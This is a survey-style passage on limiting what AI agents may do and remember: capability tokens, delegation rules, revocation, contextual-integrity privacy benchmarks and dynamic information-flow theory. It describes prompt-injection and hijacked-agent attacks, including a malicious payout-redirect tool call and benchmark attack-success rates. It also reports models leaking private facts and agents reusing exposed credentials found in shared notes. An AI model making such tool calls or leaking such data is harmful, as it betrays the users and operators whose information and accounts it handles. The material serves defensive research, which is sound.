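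*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the details of each call against a policy before running it. A developer who gives an agent a refund tool therefore also lets it choose the amount and the recipient, within any limits the payment key imposes.

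Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed tool call, of the kind a hijacked model might produce, that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code carried it out in a simulated payment system. A checking program called ScopeGate refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why its earlier attempts had failed, and it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. The prepared attacks had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number". ScopeGate could still have other faults that its designer didn't think to test.

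The finding about toolkits is better supported, because Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of two other toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three limited an agent to its task by default. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, did better because its access tokens are short-lived and work with only one server. However, it does not require permissions to narrow when one agent passes them to another.

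### Passing on part of a permission

In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), software outside the model checks each tool call the model proposes and decides whether to issue a signed token for it. The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and declared intent, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The software won't issue it if the recipient's details come only from untrusted text. Because the model declares the intent itself, a hijacked model can declare one that the policy allows.

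An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session, but can't add to it. Suppose the first token allows action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, expiry time *e*, and *d* further delegations. The new token, marked with primes, must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Suppose Ana's assistant has a token to read her medical notes, and gives part of the job to a leave planner, which in turn uses a date checker:

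| Agent | Permission | Reads allowed | Expires | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read the notes | 10 | 31 March | 2 |
| Leave planner | Read the notes | 4 | 14 March | 1 |
| Date checker | Read the notes | 1 | 7 March | 0 |

The planner's token expires on 14 March, so the planner couldn't give the date checker a token that lasts until the 21st, even though Ana's own grant runs to the end of the month. The date checker can't delegate at all. Each time it uses its token, the software verifies every delegation back to the first one, so revoking the planner's token would also stop the date checker, but not the assistant.

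The rule has gaps. The date checker needs only the dates of Ana's appointments, but *r*′ = *r* means that its token covers the full notes. A filtering proxy like the one Miller and Shapiro describe could fix this. The budget rule also compares each new token only with the one it came from, so by itself it would let the assistant give three planners 10 reads each, or 30 in all. Preventing that requires a shared count, and Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, points out that a signed token alone can't enforce that count across several copies of a service.

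Limits on further delegation are also controversial. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that these limits make systems less secure. An agent that can't delegate a permission may share its password instead, or relay the other agent's requests as its own, and the records then don't show who was responsible. AgentCap's tokens work only for the agent named on them, so another agent can't use a shared token. Relaying is harder to prevent, because a date checker with no delegations left can still read the notes and send the text to another agent.

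### Testing AgentCap and the broker

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark that hides instructions in what an agent reads. The last column shows how much AgentCap reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking.

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Loss in completed tasks |
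|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only tried to change what the agent told its user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used details the policy left unprotected. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before the tests and didn't adjust them afterwards, but they worked from the benchmarks' lists of tools and tasks. A company can't list everything its staff will ask for, so it would probably have to accept more refusals or a looser policy. Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once.

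Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, a program that stands between agents and their tools, goes further in protecting against stolen tokens by tying each token to the identity of the program that received it. A thief can't use the token elsewhere without also taking over that identity. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The forgery result is unsurprising because guessing a cryptographic signature is practically impossible.

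Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over an agent that was doing part of a larger job. The agent could take any of 8,100 actions with an ordinary shared password, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. That figure is the average size of the tasks in the simulation, so it shows that the broker enforced the limits, not that real tasks can be defined so narrowly. They used no live model, and both work for a company that sells a related product. Even a correct broker wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the permissions its task requires, such as by paying the wrong supplier when it has permission to pay any of them.

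### What revocation leaves behind

Suppose Ana gives her assistant access to her notes through a forwarding proxy, then breaks the connection on 1 April. The assistant can no longer open the notes, so it won't see new entries or pages it hadn't read. But it can keep using what it has already read, because that doesn't require a request the proxy could refuse.

Miller and Shapiro's model of capabilities treats data differently from other resources because access to data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", meaning that anyone who knows a number can use it. Each payment from a bank account, by contrast, requires a new request to the bank. Revoking a capability can therefore end an agent's power to make payments, but it can't make the agent forget the account's balance.

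One reply is that narrow grants leave less information to remove later. If Ana's proxy had released only the dates of her appointments, the assistant wouldn't have her diagnosis. This is a strong argument for limiting access before anyone reads the notes, but limiting access doesn't help with information the task requires.

Another option is for an operator to start a new agent for each task, give it no lasting memory, and delete it afterwards. This works only if the agent can't pass on what it learns. Miller and Shapiro compare the problem to typing financial data into a calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. You can be confident that the calculator won't send the data to the manufacturer, because it has no wires coming out of it. They show how to run a program with only the connections its user chooses, although they leave aside hidden channels, such as signals in the timing of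 the program's actions.

Ana's assistant isn't sealed in this way, because its summary, habit and adapter all outlast the session in which it read the notes. AgentCap also lets an agent tell others what it has read, even if they have no token for the source. Suresh and Gao leave tracking information through lasting memory to future work. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and its foundations and found the same gap more widely, with the revocation of capabilities and the integrity of lasting memory among the weak areas.

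### Using information without handing it over

A partial solution is to let the agent use information that it never sees. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) does this for passwords and keys. The agent asks a broker to send a particular kind of request to a particular address. The broker checks the request against its policy, adds the key, sends the request, and removes any credentials from the reply. The operator can then fully revoke the agent's access, because the agent never knew the key. If the agent had read the key, the operator would have to replace the key.

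In tests where a prompt told the agent to reveal a key for a web service, two systems that gave the key directly to the agent leaked it every time, while CapSeal never did. In the other security tests, none of the systems leaked the key for logging in to a remote computer or made an unauthorised request. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request.

CapSeal protects the key but not necessarily the data it gives access to. If an agent uses a hidden key to fetch Ana's medical records, it still receives the records. If her diagnosis then leaks, the operator can't fix that by replacing the key, as it could if only the key had leaked.

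Protecting the notes themselves would require a separate service to read them and do the part of the job that depends on them. The service could report to the assistant only whether Ana is available on a given day. The assistant would never learn her diagnosis, and the service could stop answering on 1 April.

The answers can still reveal a lot. Suppose Ana has treatment every third Tuesday and rests the next day. If the assistant asks about all 60 working days in 12 weeks, the answers would show that she is unavailable for two days in every three weeks, a pattern that might suggest chemotherapy. A limit of five questions would prevent the assistant from mapping the whole period, but five well-chosen dates could be enough to support an existing guess about a three-week cycle. The service could give some false answers to hide the pattern, but then the assistant might book meetings on treatment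 days.

The service could reveal less if the service itself entered Ana's leave in the calendar instead of answering questions. The assistant would still get the dates if it could read the calendar, and it could keep them after March. The service would still have the notes on 1 April, along with anything it had made from them, so the time limit on Ana's grant would have to apply to the service as well.

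## Judging each use of information by the setting it came from

Once Ana's assistant has read her appointment dates, it can use them to book her leave and later for a task she never had in mind. Revoking its token wouldn't prevent that, so a person or a program has to judge each use of the dates.

Contextual integrity is the theory that people who gather information or pass it on should follow the norms of the setting, or context, it came from (Nissenbaum 2004, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*). A hospital, an office and a friendship each have their own norms about who may tell what to whom.

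### The five parts of a flow

As researchers now use the theory, a flow of information has five parts: a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and a transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. In *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) give the example of a patient who shares their own medical data with a doctor for a check-up. They argue that we can't tell whether a flow is appropriate if any of the five is left out.

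Sorting information into "private" and "public" leaves out most of the settings it comes from. Nissenbaum's 2004 article was about surveillance in public places, which couldn't violate privacy if privacy covered only secrets. Very sensitive information can also be shared properly, as when a patient describes an illness to an ambulance crew. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum writes that people care most that personal information flows appropriately, and she concludes that privacy is not a right to control that information or to restrict access to it.

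Consent doesn't settle whether a use of information is appropriate. Websites ask people to agree to a privacy policy, but Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, objects that this assumes people can understand everything relevant to the choice when they make it. Some flows of information are appropriate without consent. American doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities, which serves the public health purposes of medicine even if a patient dislikes it.

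A flow can become wrong when only the transmission principle changes:

| Part of the flow | What Ana agreed to | After one change |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana | Ana |
| Recipient | Her workplace assistant | Her workplace assistant |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Type of information | Medical notes | Medical notes |
| Transmission principle | To schedule leave, until 31 March | For any task where it might help |

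Under the changed principle, the assistant could steer Ana away from demanding projects because of her diagnosis, and an access control list would show nothing unusual.

### What memory does to the transmission principle

An assistant with lasting memory can make this change by default. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They found that memory made something a person had said once, for one task, available for every later task.

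Seven of the 12 welcomed this because it saved them from explaining their needs again. But the assistant also used the information where it didn't belong. After one participant mentioned that caregivers prepared things in the morning, every suggestion to drink a glass of water before bed came with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even if no caregiver was there. When the same participant asked where to have dinner with a friend, the assistant said a restaurant didn't suit a diet discussed with a separate nutrition persona. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's own.

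When a fact reappeared, participants judged it mainly by its relevance to the task at hand. One also wanted the assistant to say where the fact came from and why it was bringing it up. But relevance is difficult to specify in advance. Asked when a fact should apply, one participant said, "I can't define that." Eight participants discussed a control for choosing whether the assistant should remember each message, and four rejected it.

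This is a problem for any grant that states its purpose at the start, because the person granting it can't list every future use that would fit. Yet the same participant was sure that a business assistant never needed to know about the diet. People may find it easier to rule out whole settings than to list the proper uses within one.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, and many of the participants were unusually skilled with technology. Taheri and colleagues also cite an analysis of 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the memories without being asked, so many people never decided that a passing remark should be stored as a lasting fact. It had stored health information for 35% of the users.

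*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) argues that such reuse can cause harm even if every step is lawful. In its example, national law lets a cancer survivor withhold the old diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot with memory turned on about a fear that the cancer will return. Later the chatbot helps fill in an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software reads the form and rates the applicant as a higher risk.

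KC and colleagues call a harm "compositional" if each step is lawful on its own, the harm depends on every step, and the result breaks the norms of the original setting and has a real effect on the person. One objection is that the chatbot already broke the law when it used the memory for the form, because data protection law limits reuse for new purposes. KC and colleagues reply that the operator's declared purpose was "personalised assistance", which covers both conversations. If that is right, an operator can declare a purpose so broad that it barely limits reuse.

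The case is hypothetical, and a careful applicant might have deleted the hints before sending the form. Still, it shows a weakness in how assistants choose memories. Many retrieve whatever is closest in meaning to the current request, and a form about health is close in meaning to a conversation about cancer. KC and colleagues conclude that a memory system would have to record the context in which someone gave information, then check each proposed use against that context.

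### How often models share the wrong facts

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, measured how well models make this judgement unaided. They generated ten fictional people with about 147 personal facts each and put all of a person's facts in the prompt. The models then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. On average, about seven of the facts were needed for a task and about 84 were inappropriate to share.

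The researchers labeled which facts belonged in which message by having GPT-5 answer as three kinds of people: one who guards privacy closely, one who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of sharing, and one who is unconcerned about privacy. They kept a label only if all three agreed. The main score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them.

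This score grows with use. If a fact has probability *p* of leaking in each answer, and the answers are independent, the chance that it leaks at least once in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is 33% after 40 answers and 87% after 200. A model can therefore score badly while making few mistakes per answer. The cumulative figure is still the one that matters to the user, because the user can't make a landlord forget what the landlord has learned.

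GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it answered each prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because it leaked different facts each time. The other seven models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o's figure was low partly because it included only 44% of the facts that the tasks needed. But GPT-5 included 57%, close to Qwen's 58%, and leaked far less, so a model can improve its judgement without becoming much less useful.

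Models usually found the right subject but went into too much detail. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included most of the financial facts the office needed, along with some that GPT-5 should have left out. Some errors were worse, such as telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the leaks but also made the model leave out more of what the recipient needed.

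*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) objects that many of the memories in *CIMemories* make sense only together and that much of the data has no labels. At least some of the labels are missing deliberately. About 90 of the 147 facts per task are labelled, and the rest are cases where the three imagined people disagreed or GPT-5 was unsure, so the scores cover only the clearer cases.

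*CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, reports similar mistakes in office work. In each of its 125 cases, an employee asks an agent to send a message, and the agent's searches return four facts that the recipient needs and four that should stay out of it. For example, when a data scientist asks the head of department to approve a larger budget for processors, the request should include how heavily the team uses its current processors, but not that staff played video games while the system was down.

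Nine models disclosed at least one sensitive fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. They leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates. Models that passed on more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more, with a modest correlation of 0.40. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 conveyed similar shares of the necessary facts (94.6% and 95.0%), but GPT-4.1 leaked in about half as many cases.

### When colleagues share one system

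Newer models still make these errors. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 scenarios in which coworkers use the same AI system. The paper labels each fact twice, for whether it should affect the task and for which users may see it. To schedule a meeting, for instance, the system needs the fact that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not the reason, which is a medical appointment.

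They compared a single agent that knew everything with two designs that gave each user a separate agent. In the centralised design, the agents communicated through a coordinator, and in the decentralised one they contacted each other directly. These are averages for the eight models, all of which had strict instructions to protect privacy:

| Design | Improper facts used or passed on | Facts that reached the wrong user | Necessary facts gathered | Tasks done correctly |
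|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 100% (by definition) | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Centralised | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Decentralised | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Separate agents leaked less largely because they shared less of everything. Claude Fable 5.1 did best overall in the decentralised design, completing 71.1% of tasks correctly while using or passing on 11.4% of improper facts. An improper fact counts as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower. Human reviewers disagreed with about a fifth of the labels for who may see a fact, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

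*PiSAs* comes closer than the other benchmarks to testing limits on what information may be used for, because it checks which facts an agent collects for its decision as well as what it tells people. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol collected 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, 35.7% of the private details attached to a necessary fact, and 42.9% of the facts that looked useful but that the rules for the decision excluded. An assistant planning Ana's leave would probably ignore her divorce, but it is more likely to collect her diagnosis because that seems useful.

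Giving the agents memory made leaks harder to see. With both private and shared memory, GPT-5.6 Sol's agents gathered more of the facts they needed and sent fewer improper ones in messages. But more facts reached the wrong user. Depending on the privacy instructions, the share was 14.9% to 28.0% without memory and 35.6% to 50.0% with it. The agents had stopped asking each other for information and instead read it from memory. KC and colleagues describe a real case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents left notes in shared storage during a cybersecurity test. Agents working on other tasks found the notes and used them to pass on exposed credentials.

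### Agents that work across a person's apps

An agent that operates a computer can see a person's messages, calendar and shopping list in one session. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 such agents on 117 everyday requests with no attacker involved. On average, the agents completed 68.8% of the requests and leaked something inappropriate in 67.9%.

Those rates overstate the everyday risk because a search program picked scenarios that made other models leak. Goel and Gurevych say the results are better for ranking agents than for predicting leaks in ordinary use. The ranking shows that how well an agent completes requests is largely separate from how well it avoids leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6% of the requests and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but it refused 41.9% of the requests.

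Most of the tests gave the agent a written description of the apps. When Claude Opus 4.7 operated the apps itself, it leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or other result. This sample is small, but it gives no sign that the problem disappears in a realistic setting.

One improved instruction had the agent name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing. Among requests that the agents didn't refuse, this cut leaks from 51.7% to 16.2% on average for three models, and completed requests rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Using a separate model to filter sensitive items out of the finished message also cut leaks, but completion fell to 22.5% because the filter lacked information about what the task required.

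This seems to contradict *CIMemories*, where privacy instructions made messages less complete, but the instructions were different. Those in *CIMemories* mostly told the model how much to share, while the more successful one here made it consider who would read the message. The models here were also newer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the wording.

### Training models toward the norms

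Developers can also train a model to make these judgements without special instructions. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues began with a prompt that had the model work out, before answering, which facts a task needed and which it should withhold. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for completing the task with appropriate information and penalising it for disclosing anything else. The training set had only about 700 synthetic examples.

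Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with labels from human annotators. The last three columns show another model's ratings, out of 3, of how helpful the answers were.

| Model | Leaks, original | Leaks, reasoning prompt | Leaks, trained | Helpfulness, original | Helpfulness, reasoning prompt | Helpfulness, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
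| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training cut leaks by about a third for three of the four models, with little change in helpfulness. It did not reduce leaks from Llama, which already leaked much less than the others. The test was new to the models, so what they learned applied beyond the 700 training examples, but three of the four still leaked in about a third of cases.

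The gains shrink when a model has a long memory. *It Takes Two* (2026) applied the same kind of training to a small Qwen model and tested it on *CIMemories*. After 48 tasks, the trained model had improperly revealed about 21% of the facts, compared with about 26% for the untrained one. A newer method, SelfCI, kept the figure below 5%, but that score doesn't show whether SelfCI judges better or just shares less.

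Training for privacy can also matter less than general ability. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for contextual integrity used or passed on 76.2% of the improper facts, compared with 24.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. The size difference probably explains much of the gap.

Later training can undo what a model has learned. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to disclose stored facts in the wrong setting, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. This can happen even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful. After fine-tuning an assistant on its own files, a company would therefore need to retest whether the assistant discloses information appropriately.

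### Whose norms the tests apply

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that researchers have turned the theory into a test for sensitive data. They reviewed nine earlier projects and found that all of them used substitutes for norms, such as laws, company policies or survey answers. These can differ from norms. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but still invade their privacy.

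None of the nine included the theory's last step, asking whether a flow that breaks a norm might be justified anyway or whether the norm itself is bad. This means working out who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Without this step, a test would count every useful new practice as a violation.

The newer benchmarks are open to much the same criticism. The labels in *CIMemories* come from a model imitating people's attitudes to privacy, and those in *PiSAs* come largely from regulations and workplace procedures. The criticism is weaker for clear cases, since nobody needs a full moral inquiry to see that a landlord shouldn't hear about a suspended nursing licence. *CIMemories* keeps only cases on which its three simulated people agree.

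Judging information by the setting it came from works less well for some of the leaks that Goel and Gurevych count. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send Nora a status update with the remaining items. Claude sent all 12, and four of them counted as leaks in the benchmark, including entries about a plumber and a vet. A thoughtful human assistant would probably have left those four out, but Claude followed the request literally.

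Norms also differ between people. Six of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed told assistants about their disabilities more freely than they told people, because an assistant doesn't judge. Three told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the conversation. Taheri and colleagues suggest that both groups had similar norms but different recipients in mind. This supports the theory, since a simple scale of sensitivity couldn't explain the split. It doesn't help a developer choose between the two views, because the assistant and the company both receive the information.

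A grant removes some of this uncertainty. The models in these benchmarks had to guess what a fictional person would find appropriate, but Ana said what her notes were for, so her assistant only has to decide whether a task fits that purpose. A company could also settle a disputed question once, such as whether assistants may use health information to suggest lighter work, and give every model the answer.

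A clear norm does not guarantee that a model relying on its own judgement will follow it. GPT-5 revealed different facts in response to identical prompts. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that models change their verdicts on an information flow when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers. Software should therefore enforce any rule that is precise enough for it, as Baracaldo advises for models trained to refuse unauthorised requests.

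### Uses that labels and tokens can't judge

A label or token can state a purpose such as "scheduling leave", but software can't tell by comparing words whether that purpose includes arranging cover for Ana's work. That depends on why she shared the notes. Telling her colleagues when she will be away fits her purpose, and they need the dates to arrange cover, but they don't need to know the reason for her absence.

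Contextual integrity can also justify a use that the grant doesn't cover. If Ana collapsed at work, telling the ambulance crew about her treatment would follow the norms of emergency care, even though it would have nothing to do with scheduling leave. Contextual integrity can also help identify a wrong that no single check would catch, as with the cancer survivor's insurance form.

Labels and judgement work better together. When Gupta and colleagues gave the system each necessary fact without the private detail, plus a note about what was private, violations fell substantially. They call this condition idealised because somebody has to know in advance which facts a task will need. With a grant, somebody already knows at least part of this. Software could store Ana's purpose with every memory made from her notes and block the memory in settings she has ruled out, such as performance reviews.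 The model would then have to judge only uses that neither clearly fit her purpose nor fall in those settings. This works only if the purpose stays attached to the memory, but in tests by Cerruti and colleagues, models changed the terms of stored permissions as they rewrote them.

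## Whether ending a permission should reach what was already learned

Even when the terms of a permission are fully preserved, people can disagree about what must stop when it ends. Ana's grant ended on 31 March, so her assistant must stop opening her medical notes. It is less clear whether the assistant must also stop using what it learned from them in March.

One answer is that information, once properly released, stays released. The assistant read the notes with Ana's permission, and nobody can undo having read something. A duty to forget could also destroy work that was done legitimately while the permission held. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards a General-Purpose Dynamic Information Flow Policy*, describe a customer who rents a book and takes notes from half of it. When the rental ends, she loses the book but keeps her notes.

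The opposing answer is that use must stop when a time-limited grant expires, because the grant only ever covered that period. Otherwise the end date would mean little, because the recipient could copy everything on the last day. Li and Zhang give the example of a shop that takes a customer's credit card number for a purchase. The shop may not keep the number once the payment is complete, even though the customer supplied it willingly.

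A computer can't distinguish the book case from the card case by tracking the data. In both, a program copies something while it has permission, the permission ends, and the program then outputs the copy. Li and Zhang note that most definitions of revocation allow that output for the book, while definitions of erasure forbid it for the card. The cases differ in what the owner granted, so somebody has to specify what that was.

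### Programs that are secure on only one reading

Noninterference, the strict standard for fixed labels, is fairly easy to define because the permissions never change. Once they can change while a program runs, experts disagree about which programs are secure. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, sorted out these disagreements. They call each type of flow that some definitions accept and others reject a "facet". Three of their facets matter most when a permission ends:

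| Step | Direct release | Replaying | Time-transitive flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A screen gets permission to show a salary | A customer subscribes to an online magazine | A patient lets a hospital use their data |
| 2 | The screen shows only "Hello" | The customer downloads an issue | The hospital copies the data |
| 3 | The permission ends | The subscription lapses | The patient leaves and ends the permission |
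| 4 | The screen shows the salary | The customer downloads the same issue again | Dr Phil joins the hospital and reads the copy |

**Direct release** treats information as released once a policy permits it to flow, whether or not anyone sends it, so the salary example counts as secure. The definition makes sense if the recipient is another program that can read everything it has permission to see, since it may already have the salary. It makes much less sense for a person looking at a screen, who has learned nothing by step 3.

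Suppose Ana's assistant never opened page ten of her notes. Direct release would let it open that page in April because it could have done so in March. Few people would accept this, and seven of the nine earlier definitions that Broberg and colleagues compared rule it out. Even direct release wouldn't cover notes from a new appointment in April, because those notes didn't exist while the permission lasted.

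**Replaying** means releasing the same information again. If the first download released the magazine issue permanently, the second reveals nothing new and is secure. If the customer paid for access during a fixed period, a second download after that period is insecure, even if the customer still has the old copy. Of the nine definitions, four allow replaying, four forbid it and one leaves the choice open.

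A middle position, called weak replaying, allows a repeat only while the recipient still holds the information. Suppose a program writes a credit card number to a log, and the permission to do so then ends. The program may write the number again while it is still in the log, because doing so adds no information. After someone clears the log, writing the number again would require a new permission.

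In a **time-transitive flow**, information reaches a recipient through an intermediary, although the source never had permission to send it there directly. The patient shared data with the hospital only during treatment, and Dr Phil arrived after that. Most people would call the flow from the patient to Dr Phil a leak. But the same pattern is harmless when the intermediate step makes the information safe. For example, a website may remove malicious code from a visitor's text before storing it in a database where the raw text was never permitted.

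Training can resemble either case. If Ana's adapter can reproduce her diagnosis, a colleague who gets access to the adapter in April is in Dr Phil's position. If the adapter learned only how to lay out a leave request, training worked more like the website's filter.

Broberg and colleagues advise designers to decide which flows they want to accept before writing a formal definition. Their cautionary example is Rx, a system whose designers set out to prevent cases like Dr Phil's but wrote a formal definition of security that accepts them.

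### What the observer remembers

Whether repeating information reveals anything depends on what the recipient remembers. *Learning is Change in Knowledge* (Askarov and Chong, 2012) therefore defines security by what an observer learns from each output and lets the observer's memory vary.

Let *K* be the set of possibilities that an observer can't rule out, so a smaller set means more knowledge. Let *P* be the set of possibilities that the current policy doesn't allow the observer to rule out. Suppose a film has four possible endings, A to D, and the real one is A. Before watching, a subscriber has *K* = {A, B, C, D}. Afterwards, *K* = {A}. When the subscription lapses, the policy no longer allows the subscriber to learn the ending, so *P* = {A, B, C, D}.

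A simple rule would require *P* to be contained in *K* at all times. The subscriber who has seen the film breaks that rule even if the service now shows only the words "No subscription". Askarov and Chong instead judge the change in knowledge:

*P* ∩ *K*(before) ⊆ *K*(after).

For a subscriber who remembers the film, *K*(before) is {A}. The message passes the test, but so does a second showing of the film, because the subscriber learns nothing from it. For a subscriber who has forgotten the film, *K*(before) is all four endings. The message still passes, but a second showing reduces *K* to {A} and fails. A program can therefore be secure against an observer with perfect memory and insecure against one with a weaker memory.

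In *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, Ahmadian and Balliu (2022) consider three observers. One has perfect recall, one has bounded memory and remembers only a set number of outputs, and one is "forgetful" and loses what it learned from earlier outputs whenever the policy changes. They use the forgetful observer to express the rule that a system must follow today's policy whatever the recipient already knows, without claiming that anyone forgets in this way. For example, a company should refuse to give a former employee its files again, even if the employee saved copies at home.

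They argue that revoking information is meaningless if an observer with perfect recall already knows it, and they call such a policy change inconsistent. The system can reject the change or repair the policy by replacing *P* with *P* ∩ *K*. In the film example, the repaired policy is {A}, which allows for the subscriber already knowing the ending. They tested this on a small simulated social network in which a user stopped following someone and lost access to that person's posts. The program was secure for a forgetful observer, but for one with perfect recall the policy change was inconsistent because the former follower had already read some of the posts.

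Ahmadian and Balliu use salaries to show a weakness in assuming a forgetful observer. Suppose Alice and Bob both let Eve learn what they earn, but the program shows her only their average, $50,000. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Eve Bob's salary, $40,000, which he still lets her see. Eve can now work out that Alice earns 2 × 50,000 − 40,000, or $60,000. The program is secure against a forgetful observer, who no longer has the average. A check for perfect recall would have flagged the policy change, because Eve already knew something about Alice's salary. A system that checks only its new outputs can therefore complete a disclosure that the owner tried to stop.

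Li and Zhang's Dynamic Release accommodates both views of what the end of a permission requires. A designer specifies when permissions change and marks the policy as persistent or transient. Once a permission ends, a persistent policy still lets a program repeat what it has already revealed. A transient policy doesn't, even if the observer remembers the earlier outputs, because the definition is based on what the latest output would reveal without them. The same definition covers releasing a secret, erasing data, granting access and revoking it.

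Li and Zhang tried Dynamic Release on 58 small programs, 35 of them from earlier papers, and it classified all 58 correctly. A definition based on an observer who remembers only the last output got 50 right. But Li and Zhang had marked each policy as persistent or transient beforehand, so the test shows that their definition can express either choice, but not which one suits a particular grant.

### Readers, agents and models

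A person who has read an answer is closest to the observer with perfect recall, because people who forget may still have notes and screenshots. If the assistant told Ana's manager in March why she would be away, ending the grant can't undo that. It can only stop the assistant from repeating the explanation to the manager or giving it to somebody else.

An agent without lasting memory can use only the text that fits in its prompt. A memory store brings it closer to perfect recall of whatever it saved. Unlike a person, it can also be made to forget when a permission ends, provided that its operator can find and delete all the relevant memories.

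A trained model fits none of the three descriptions well. It tends to keep what its training data repeated, as the Enron experiment showed, whereas a bounded observer keeps what it saw most recently. The model's recall is imperfect but doesn't fade when a permission ends, because the weights stay the same until someone changes them.

The model is part of the program as well as an observer, and each of its answers is a new output to somebody. The argument that nobody can unread a letter therefore applies to Ana's manager but not to her assistant, which her employer can alter, block or delete. For a grant with an end date, this favors stopping use of the information wherever the operator still controls it.

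The case for permanence is stronger when what remains is a general skill, like the reader's own notes on the rented book. It is also strong for the results of permitted use. Nobody would expect Ana's employer to cancel the leave the assistant booked for her in March.

These definitions can guide the terms of a grant, but they can't yet be used to certify a model. They require an analyst to work out which secrets are consistent with a given output. Ahmadian and Balliu's social network had 659 lines of code, and their tool slowed down on complex programs. Nobody can calculate *K* in this way for a language model with billions of weights.

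### Withdrawal and erasure under the GDPR

Under Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can withdraw consent at any time, but this doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. So if Ana's consent was valid, her employer lawfully used her notes in March. To keep using them in April, it would need another legal ground.

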